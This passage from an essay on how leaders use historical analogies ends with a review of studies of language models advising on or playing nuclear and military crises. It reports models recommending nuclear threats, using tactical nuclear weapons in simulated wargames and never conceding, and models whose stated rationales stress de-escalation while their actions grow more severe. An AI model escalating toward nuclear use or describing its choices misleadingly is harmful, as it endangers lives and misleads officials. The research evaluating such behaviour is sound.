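The memorandum's troop comparison also depends on who is counted. In the early 1950s, the French side outnumbered its opponents 470,000 to 350,000, or about 1.3 to 1. By June 1965, the Americans and South Vietnamese had 320,000 men against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, a better ratio of about 1.6 to 1. Bundy noted, however, that North Vietnam had a regular army of more than 300,000 "in the background". If that army joined in, the communist side would outnumber the other by about three to two.

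Ball wrote in *Compromise Solution for South Vietnam* (1965), which he presented to Johnson on 1 July, that nobody could assure the president of victory, however many hundred thousand foreign troops he sent. Johnson took the doubt seriously but still sent the troops. At the July meeting, he asked what would stop North Vietnam from matching 100,000 Americans with 100,000 men of its own, and one of his two "basic" worries was whether Westerners could ever win a war in Asia.

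These men discussed three past wars in some detail, but they questioned the analogy against intervention much harder than the one for it.

### Suez, 1956

The analogy with Munich led Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, into trouble over Suez. After Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, Eden wrote to President Eisenhower to win American support for using force. *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) quotes the letter, in which Eden recalled how Hitler had built up his position through a series of planned moves that most of Western Europe had tolerated and excused. He called the seizure of the canal the opening move in a campaign to drive Western influence out of the Arab countries.

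Eden expected Eisenhower to reply that it would be better to wait until Nasser had shown his intentions clearly. Eden said that the same argument had prevailed in 1936, the year Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. Eden's clever rebuttal makes the analogy almost impossible to test, because even if Nasser did not behave aggressively, Eden could still liken him to Hitler in 1936.

Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956. Eisenhower opposed them, the pound came under pressure, and Britain had to stop. The Munich analogy had led Eden to focus on the danger of underestimating an enemy, but he failed because he misjudged how an ally would react, a danger he could not have learned about from Munich. Eden had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 in a dispute over how to deal with the dictators, so it is understandable that he thought first of the 1930s.

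### Which events leaders learn from

Eden fits a pattern that the political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). According to Mumford's summary of Jervis, leaders tend to draw analogies from events they experienced themselves, from events that marked their generation as it became politically aware, and from the last war. Mumford adds events that are famous across generations, which is why leaders still invoke Munich after the people who were there have died.

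The reasons a past event is easy to remember have little to do with whether it resembles the present one. In 1973, the historian Ernest May found that policymakers often settled on the first comparison that came to mind without testing its relevance (reported in Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, 2024).

Jervis also thought that leaders pay too much attention to what happened and too little to why. For example, when a government stands firm and the opponent backs down, people conclude that firmness worked. According to a review of the book's 2017 edition on The Cove, an Australian Army website, Jervis argued that leaders underestimate the factors they did not control, avoid whatever has just failed, and repeat whatever has just succeeded in later situations where it does not fit. His phrase for this last habit was "nothing fails like success".

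His evidence came mostly from diplomatic history, where it is hard to know what a leader would have done without the remembered event. An experiment can vary the memory and hold everything else constant. Gilovich (1981) ran three such experiments in *Seeing the past in the present*. In the first, 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated invented American football players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played in the same position.

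In the third experiment, 42 political science students read about an invented international crisis and recommended what the United States should do. Some versions contained details that recalled the period before the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in railway boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others recalled Vietnam, with refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. Students who read the 1930s versions recommended a more forceful American response, even though the name of a meeting room cannot affect whether an intervention will work.

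The experiment shows that superficial resemblance can change a recommendation, but with only 42 students and one crisis, it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect. A foreign minister also knows far more than an undergraduate about the case at hand, though the coaches and sportswriters, who judged players for a living, are some evidence that expertise does not remove the problem. The retrieval systems described earlier are also vulnerable to superficial resemblance if their measure of distance includes features that do not matter.

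### Knowing how it ended

Leaders who draw on a past case already know its outcome when they judge what it showed. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 article, tested how much this knowledge distorts judgment. He gave students in Israel a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group. All five groups then estimated, from the description, how likely each outcome had been. The table shows the average estimates in one version, with 20 students in each group.

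| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Only the first ending is true, but students judged whichever ending they had read to be more likely. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, which covered four events. The effect appeared in all 24 and averaged 10.8 percentage points. This is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more predictable than it was.

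Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. In the description, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students told that the British won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on average, while those told that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.11. A historian would presumably mention the officers' caution after a British victory but might leave it out after a defeat. The record of past crises consists largely of summaries by people who knew how each one ended, so it tends to favour facts that explain the ending.

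It can be reasonable to change an estimate after learning what happened. If similar armies fight several times and one side keeps winning, an observer should raise their estimate of that side's chances. Fischhoff therefore tested whether people could set aside their knowledge of the ending when asked to. He told another 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known it, and their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. When 94 others had to guess what uninformed people would say, the difference was 8.7 points.

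In an earlier study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not.

An average shift of about ten points is modest, but Fischhoff worried about its effect on learning. People who remember the past as less surprising than it was have less reason to revise the beliefs that failed to predict it. A leader who thinks the last crisis went much as expected will apply the same theory to the next one.

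Hindsight also affects how we read the meetings of 1965. Ball looks wise because we know that South Vietnam fell ten years later. In 1965, a reasonable official could have thought that Ball's comparison with the French war gave too little weight to American airpower and money. Bundy's memorandum deserves criticism for comparing the wars at different stages, which he could have noticed at the time, but not simply because the war went badly.

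### How these mistakes match the statistical ones

People remember vivid events more readily than dull ones, which produces a form of selection bias. In 100 hypothetical cases, a government gives in to a rival's demand. The rival is satisfied in 70 of them and demands more in the other 30. The successful concessions are dull, so people remember only seven of them, along with 24 of the failures. Concessions fail in 77 per cent of the remembered cases (24 of 31), although the true rate is 30 per cent.

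A large data set corrects this error, since the ICB catalogue includes hundreds of crises that no president remembers. But even a computer that stored every crisis would have no record of Fearon's missing disputes, because they never became crises.

Crediting an action with a success it did not cause resembles confounding. In 2007, the United States sent extra troops to Iraq, and violence fell. Advocates of counter-insurgency, including General David Petraeus, used this partial success to argue for a similar approach in Afghanistan. But Stieb (2024) explains in *History Has No Lessons for You* that Sunni communities in Iraq had turned against al-Qaeda at about the same time, and that the troops could not have consolidated their gains without them. Afghanistan had no equivalent movement, and its insurgents were rural and had a safe haven across the border.

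The Iraq troop surge is an imperfect example of confounding, because a confounder has to influence the action as well as the outcome. The Sunni revolt was a confounder only if it encouraged Washington to send troops. If it merely happened at the same time, it was a coincidence, and its effect would have averaged out over a large enough sample of surges. The generals had only one surge, so they couldn't tell the two problems apart.

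A leader shaped by a single war is generalising from one case. In the invented example, a leader whose formative experience was a concession would have a 30 per cent chance of learning that concessions invite aggression and a 70 per cent chance of learning that they bring peace. Either way, the leader would not learn that concessions fail three times in ten. Asking more advisers does not help if they all lived through the same event, because ten cabinet members who remember Munich are still drawing on one case.

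Preparing for the last war is the usual example of non-stationarity. After their landings at Gallipoli failed in 1915, the British concluded that attacks from the sea were unlikely to succeed, according to The Cove's summary of Jervis. The Americans, who had not taken part, saw that new doctrine and technology could solve the problems, and developed the methods they later used against Japan.

The match is weakest here. If conditions change, it is sensible to give recent events more weight, as a statistician would. The British erred by drawing a general rule from one recent failure without asking which of its causes would last. Leaders also make the opposite mistake of giving old events too much weight. Lodge brought up Munich 27 years after it happened, and George H. W. Bush applied it to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait after 52 years.

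Two further differences limit the comparison between leaders and algorithms. First, leaders have motives. An official who wants a war can look for a case that supports it, and more data will not fix that, whereas a confounded data set misleads even people who want the truth. Second, people can reason about causes in a way that success rates do not allow. Ball saw that the guerrillas had been able to avoid battle and asked whether they could do so again, a question that did not depend on how often foreign armies had lost in Asia. One case is enough to raise such a question, but not to estimate how likely the answer is.

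### Do analogies cause decisions or justify them?

Historians have good reason to suspect that leaders choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. If so, their misuse of history is a problem of rhetoric, and better history would not improve their decisions. A book chapter from Brookings (2016) claims that for every case in which policymakers seem interested in learning from history, there is another in which they use it to defend a decision they have already made. This is an impression, not a count, but few readers of political speeches would find it implausible.

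It is hard to tell whether analogies influence decisions, because prior beliefs may explain both. A president who fears communist expansion will find the Munich analogy convincing and will also favour intervention. Analogies would then correlate with decisions even if they had no effect on them.

The private documents Khong uses help with part of this problem. Lodge invoked Munich in a closed meeting with colleagues who already had the facts, so he was not trying to win over voters. But officials also have to persuade each other, and Johnson had said that morning, before Ball presented his alternative, that he felt there was "very little alternative" to the present course. Khong's argument about Korea is better evidence, because an analogy used only to justify the war would not explain why Johnson fought it with such restraint. Even so, a president who knew that China bordered North Vietnam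 could have worried about Chinese intervention without thinking of Korea in 1950.

Prior beliefs cannot explain the result of Gilovich's experiment in this way, because the students did not choose which version of the crisis they read. The experiment shows that analogies can affect judgment, but not how much they affected it in 1965.

Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, reviewed the evidence on whether leaders learn from experience and concluded that their inferences often affect policy far more than normal rules of evidence would justify. Mumford thinks that since the start of the "War on Terror", leaders have increasingly used analogies for ideological justification rather than reasoning, but some of his own examples suggest otherwise. At a private meeting the day after the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush complained that everyone was thinking of the Gulf War, which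 he considered the wrong analogy. He and his colleagues also had Vietnam in mind, but Bush feared losing the public's trust, Colin Powell feared fighting without a coherent plan, and Donald Rumsfeld disliked pauses in bombing. They all seem to have been using Vietnam to think, but each man may already have believed the lesson he took from it.

Blair and colleagues tested whether leaders can win public support by justifying a policy with a historical analogy. In three survey experiments, they showed 4,444 Americans invented crises set in 2030. In one crisis, China invaded Taiwan and the president proposed a strong military response. Some people read only that, while others also read that the president had compared the situation to Munich. Averaged over the three surveys, adding an analogy raised the share who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It improved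 opinions of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points.

That benefit was measured against a president who gave no reason. In the third survey, some people read that the president relied on his "gut" and others that he relied on advice from the State and Defense Departments. The analogy did better than the gut feeling but no better than the expert advice. Comparisons with Vietnam and the Philippine–American War had no clear effect. The president used them to explain why he would not overthrow the Iranian government, which gave people no direct reason to support the limited strike he had chosen.

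Real speeches have had less effect. Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *Your Past is my Present*, tested excerpts from speeches in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appealed to each audience's history. Britons read about the Second World War, Americans about Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 2001, and Germans and Israelis about the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries but raised support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people already thought their government was doing too little. Shulman and colleagues (2025) found that explicit analogies between another conflict and the Israeli–Palestinian one were ineffective. Telling people about the other conflict and its peace process, without mentioning their own, worked better.

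These results suggest that analogies are a mediocre way to sell a policy, since quoting an expert works as well. Blair and colleagues suggest that leaders may keep using analogies because they help leaders decide, or because leaders overestimate their effect on the public. The surveys don't show which explanation is right. Someone who finds an analogy persuasive will probably expect others to find it persuasive too, so many leaders probably use the same analogy both to decide on a policy and to sell it.

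### When analogies serve leaders well

Analogies did some good in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Several of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted a surprise air strike on the Soviet missiles. Others objected that this would be Pearl Harbor in reverse. Research by Dominic Tierney, cited by Blair and colleagues, shows that Kennedy's moral view of Pearl Harbor affected which military options he preferred. According to Levy, Kennedy had also drawn on Munich. Munich was a reason not to accept the missiles and Pearl Harbor was a reason not to attack without warning, and the naval quarantine was compatible with both.

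Kennedy's decision against a surprise air strike on Cuba looks even better now, because Soviet forces there had nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. The analogy with Pearl Harbor raised a moral objection to a surprise attack, but it could not have revealed those weapons. It may still have helped to prevent a disaster, because the strike would have been more dangerous than its supporters thought. But the peaceful ending does not prove that a strike would have led to war.

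Some critics of analogies think leaders would do even worse without history. Stieb, who teaches at the US Naval War College, warns against "lessons" because specific ones rarely apply to new cases and general ones are usually trite. In the 1990 debate over Kuwait, supporters of war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler and opponents feared another Vietnam, but neither comparison settled what to do. Stieb also thinks that more knowledge of Arab resentment of Western power might have made the United States more cautious before it invaded Iraq in 2003. He thinks the American officials who flew to Baghdad that year with books about the reconstruction of Germany and Japan should have studied the history of Iraq.

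This seems right, and it changes what a leader should look for in the past. A government can use the history of Iraq to learn about Iraq without assuming that it resembles another country, but applying lessons from post-war Germany requires that assumption. The claim that history improves decisions still rests mostly on examples like this one, where we know the decision went badly and can easily find a book that the decision-makers should have read.

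The case against analogies has the same weakness, because scholars tend to study them after disasters. Levy lists five leaders who invoked Munich: Truman in Korea, Eden at Suez, Kennedy over Cuba, Johnson in Vietnam and George H. W. Bush in the Gulf. Suez and Vietnam are the famous failures, but South Korea survived, the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and Iraqi troops left Kuwait. By that rough measure, three of the five cases succeeded and two failed, which doesn't show whether invoking Munich helps or harms.

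A fair test of whether analogies mislead leaders would compare leaders who relied on them with leaders who faced similar crises and did not. Researchers would have to include minor decisions as well as famous ones, and establish what each leader was thinking. This would be very hard, because historians can quote a leader who mentioned Munich but may find no evidence that another leader decided without any precedent in mind.

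## What language models do when asked for crisis advice

Researchers can give a language model the same crisis hundreds of times, change one detail and count how often the advice changes, whereas they cannot rerun the meetings of 1965 without the Munich analogy. The model's advice changes a good deal, sometimes even when the question stays the same, for reasons that are still unclear.

### How a language model takes in crisis history

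Training a language model to predict the next word reduces its average error over all the words in its training text, so an event influences the model roughly in proportion to how much people have written about it. The Cuban Missile Crisis is only one of 512 crises in the ICB data, but books about it fill several library shelves, while many of the others get a few pages.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments stood firm in ten crises and that firmness worked in four of them. One of the four is famous and has 910 written accounts, while the other nine crises have ten accounts each. The success rate per crisis is 40 per cent, but the success rate per account is

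(910 + 3 × 10) / 1,000 = 94%

A model that had learned only to continue accounts of past crises would follow "the government stood firm" with "and its opponent backed down" far more often than opponents actually backed down. The accounts also contain hindsight bias, since most of the writers knew how the crisis ended.

Claims about how hindsight and uneven coverage affect a model's advice are mostly inference. Researchers have measured how advice varies with the country named in a question and with the language of the model's reasoning. They have not shown that hindsight or uneven coverage causes this variation, because they compared finished models whose training text is secret. To find out, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different accounts of the same crises. Uneven coverage does not necessarily ruin a model's advice, because the training text also includes statistics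 books with warnings against relying on famous cases, and developers later *fine-tune* the model, training it further on examples or ratings of good answers.

### The CSIS and Scale AI benchmarks

CSIS and Scale AI have built two benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for this kind of advice. Scale AI sells planning software to the Pentagon, so it has a stake in the market it is testing, though the models do not look good on either benchmark.

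*Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. DeepSeek V3, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which summarises more than 60,000 answers, all the models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. CSIS attributes this to the training data but did not test that explanation.

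Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) announced the second benchmark on 3 December. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, describes its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The experts who wrote the scenarios drew partly on the ICB data but removed details that identified the historical cases. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed state and chooses among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced 380,560 answers.

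The share of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in 2 per cent or more of its answers. But the same prompt often got different answers.

| Model | Escalation prompts on which all five runs agree | Prompts on which some runs go nuclear and others do not |
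|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that recommendation. An official who asks five times still has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). The researchers shuffled the options on every run and used a setting that allows some randomness, so some variation between answers was expected. Reducing the randomness would make an adviser's answers more repeatable without making them better. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

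The advice also depended on which state was asking. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear recommendations was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine states. France's rate was about the same as Russia's. In the first benchmark, by contrast, the Western powers got the more aggressive advice. The two sets of results come from different models and questions, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but a single "pro-Western" or "anti-Western" bias is unlikely to describe both.

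Some of the variation between countries may be correct, because a good adviser would take account of each country's nuclear policy. Pakistan's government does threaten early nuclear use, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The benchmark has no right answers and no human answers for comparison, so it can't show which differences are sensible and which reflect prejudice.

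The same follow-up test showed that the options offered can change the models' answers. The researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, and the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on conditions, which the original menu did not allow. In the main test, GLM had declined to cooperate 72 per cent of the time and Gemini 69 per cent, and some of those refusals may have occurred only because the menu had no option for conditional cooperation.

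### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

A multiple-choice question covers one decision, but in a real crisis an opponent responds. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models in simulated wargames and found some form of escalation in all five and, in rare cases, the use of nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports much more nuclear use. Payne ran 21 games in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and Payne ranked them on a numerical scale hidden from the models. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced the chosen action with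 a more aggressive one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines had a large effect, especially on GPT-5.2. The table excludes the three games in which a model played itself. On Payne's scale, 450 is tactical nuclear use and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

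| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won by Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Games won by Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Games won by GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |

Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have called it a very cautious adviser. Payne points out that each deadline was tied to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change in its behavior under deadlines. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by escalating GPT-5.2 moves that were already extreme.

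A 95 per cent rate of nuclear use is far higher than the real record suggests. All of the 20 or so crises between nuclear-armed states ended without nuclear use, which is compatible with a risk of up to about 14 per cent per crisis. If the risk had been 95 per cent, the chance of that record would be 0.05²⁰, or practically zero. So either these models behave very differently from human leaders, or the games were far more dangerous than the crises leaders have faced.

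There is good reason to suspect that the design of the games influenced the results. Payne's scenarios included fears of a first strike and threats to a regime's survival. One of the two leaders was written as risk-tolerant, and in some scenarios the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The models were also playing to win as heads of government, which is a different job from advising one.

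### Comparisons with people and with past crises

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with students at American universities who had played four simulations about the Arctic, the Middle East, the Taiwan dispute and an American wildfire. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The table shows how often a model picked the same action as the students.

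| Model | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random guessing would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, depending on how many options were on the menu. Four models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

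Solopova and colleagues take the drop in agreement from the first round to the second to mean that models and people diverge as a crisis grows more complex, but the design of the study could also explain it. The wildfire simulation produced the most agreement but had only one round, so it raises the first-round figure and is missing from the second. The students also discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks a model for both rounds in a single answer. Unless the models got those results in some other way, they made their second-round choices without information the students had.

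Agreement with the students doesn't show that the models chose well, because students are not statesmen. The more useful finding may be that all six models chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students did, yet the most common theme in the models' explanations was stability and de-escalation. An official who read only the explanations could miss the change. Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that used a tougher comparison group, national-security experts. Models in that experiment were significantly more aggressive than the experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

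*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) compared models' choices with data on past crises, including the ICB's, and had no human players. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. With a neutral prompt, 10.7 per cent of the actions were escalatory. The share rose to 28.6 per cent when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility, and was 10.9 per cent when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

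These figures need care because the archive mixes real model answers with games that a stand-in program generated. Adl and Williams could not confirm that any Danish or Chinese game was real, so they base their main results on the English games. But 15 per cent of the 2,572 English games are also in doubt, with 317 classed as mock and 70 as uncertain. The main sample includes them, since 2,572 games of 30 decisions each, minus 23 excluded decisions, give exactly its 77,137 decisions. If the doubtful games are spread evenly across the prompts, they are too few to explain an 18-point rise, but they could have changed its size.

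A model that closely matched the ICB data would escalate about as often as governments did in the crises that entered the record. This would not show that the model gives good advice, because those governments may have been wrong to escalate, and the record leaves out the disputes that never became crises.

### Newer models

The makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini have since replaced the models in all of these tests with newer ones. Few results exist for the newer models, but *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) reports an informal experiment on some of them. In one scenario, a country at war can save 1,000 of its own civilians only by destroying a missile battery, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. GPT,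 Grok, Mistral and Kimi ordered it in most runs, regardless of nationality.

Fitoussi did not find this pattern in Claude Opus 5.5, and found only a weaker version in Claude Haiku 5.5. Since results can differ between models that one company sells at the same time, a result from GPT-5.2 is weak evidence of how its successors would behave. A government would have to test the exact system it meant to use, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed it.

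### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, published on the national-security website War on the Rocks in September 2026, League and Dawson (2026) answer that nobody knows. They ran a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

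League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition, but they acknowledge that a few runs of each version cannot prove this. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. Either the objectives or the way players chose moves might explain why League and Dawson's first two versions stayed calm.

They quote a rival explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that is "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies" and contains relatively little reasoning about de-escalation. This is plausible because strategists wrote a lot about nuclear coercion during the Cold War. But the training text was presumably the same in all three versions of the Red and Blue game, so it cannot by itself explain why only the third went nuclear. It could still explain what a model does once it has an objective,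 since the model may choose methods associated with similar goals in its training text.

Fine-tuning explains restraint better than it explains escalation. Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, gave GPT-5.2 a tendency to avoid escalation that a deadline could overcome, though he adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Another experiment makes it hard to believe that this tendency is general. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. GPT-5.2, which had been passive in Payne's open-ended games, recommended a launch in all 90 of its English runs, including 30 in which its side was already certain to win.

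Touchent mainly tested the effect of the prompt's language. In the scenario where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. He varied the language of the question and the language of the reasoning separately to find out which mattered, with 30 runs of each combination.

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
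|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launch | 37% launch |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launch | 7% launch |

The language of the reasoning mattered more. The tests are also sensitive to small changes in the prompt, since just adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

The Japanese answers often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings, and notes that Japanese Wikipedia has articles on the pianos and streetcars that survived them, while English Wikipedia does not. This is perhaps the best evidence that training text affects crisis advice, since the model and the scenario stayed the same. But fine-tuning may also work differently in different languages, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training text. The effect was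 not general either, as five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate was 53 per cent in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese.

Of the three explanations, scenario design has the strongest support, because researchers can change a scenario and observe the effect. Objectives, deadlines and a hint of coercion all seem to matter. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, notes that in some designs a model referees the game as well as playing it. The model's wording then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so the referee can cause escalation too.

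But the design cannot be the whole explanation, because models differ within the same design. The prompt about acquiring Greenland raised Kimi K2.6's escalation score about 12 times as much as it raised Claude Opus 4.7's. The design explanation is not reassuring either. Leaders ask for advice because they want something, so a real adviser would nearly always have an objective, and often a deadline.

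### Do models reason from historical analogies?

None of these experiments directly tests how a model chooses or applies a past case, and such tests seem to be rare. The nuclear benchmark deliberately removes the history from its scenarios. Solopova and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier incidents but did not vary it.

The models in Payne's games wrote about credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity, the general lessons strategists draw from past crises. In Touchent's experiment, no model mentioned Hiroshima, Nagasaki or any other event in nuclear history, even when it reasoned in Japanese and declined to launch. These results hint that a model can absorb a lesson from history and apply it without naming the case. Such advice would be harder to challenge than Lodge's remark about Munich, because an official reading it would have no source case to compare with the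 present one.

Gilovich's experiment with political science students would be easy to repeat on a model. A researcher could write two versions of the same invented crisis, one with refugees in boxcars and one with refugees in small boats, run each a few hundred times and compare the advice. In a second test, the researcher could ask the model to name the most similar past crises before it advises, and check whether it picks the famous ones. Neither test would require access to the training text.

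### Why replaying old crises is a leaky test

Researchers cannot reliably check whether a language model gives good advice by giving it the facts of an old crisis, hiding the ending and comparing its answer with what happened. This test fails because of leakage, which means that the answers were already in the model's training data. A model that predicts a peaceful end to the Cuban Missile Crisis may only be reproducing the ending from that data.

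Suppose a model recognises 60 per cent of the crises in a test and gets all of those right, while on the rest it does no better than a coin toss. Its score is

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%

In a new crisis, the same model would be right half the time. Telling it to forget how a past crisis ended does not solve the problem. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research in which models told to pretend ignorance did not reliably do so. Fischhoff's students had the same difficulty. Removing names and dates helps only if the model cannot recognise the crisis from what remains.

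Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using a war that began after the models' training ended. They picked 11 moments in the Middle East conflict of 2026, from 27 February, the day before Israel and the United States struck Iran, to 6 March, when Iran apologised to neighbouring countries. At each moment, the models received only the news published up to then. The models answered 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether particular kinds of escalation would follow, and five open-ended ones.

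The models often focused on incentives and material limits rather than political rhetoric, and some predicted escalation before the fighting began. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors and ambiguous signals. This is a weakness for crisis advice, which is largely about such politics. They first predicted that the conflict would be contained quickly, then shifted towards predicting a long one as the news came in.

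This is a much cleaner test than a replay, but some hindsight remains. The researchers chose the 11 moments after seeing which events had turned out to matter, and merely asking a question can reveal something about what happened. All 42 questions also concern one week of one war, so they provide far less evidence than 42 independent tests would.

Tests on crises that a model hasn't seen in training will be scarce. The ICB data end in 2021, before any current model finished training, so all 512 crises could have been in the training data. About five new crises occur each year. If a company replaces its model after six months, only two or three will have occurred in that time to test it on.

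### Forecasting what will happen and advising what to do

Models have become very good at forecasting new events. Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, compares AI bots with professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, which rules out most leakage. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* covers questions from May to August 2026. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points about a year before the spring 2026 round.

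A system can predict crises as well as the professionals without understanding what causes them to go wrong. A forecaster estimates what will happen given what leaders are likely to do, while an adviser has to know what would happen if a leader did something else. Here are two invented worlds in which the same leader faces the same crisis.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the leader offers talks | 90% | 90% |
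| Chance that the leader issues an ultimatum | 10% | 10% |
| Risk of war after talks | 10% | 15% |
| Risk of war after an ultimatum | 50% | 5% |
| Overall risk of war | 14% | 14% |

A forecast of 14 per cent is exactly right in both worlds and, over many such crises, would get the same excellent score in each. A perfect forecasting record therefore cannot show whether the forecaster believes in World A, where the leader should offer talks, or World B, where an ultimatum is safer.

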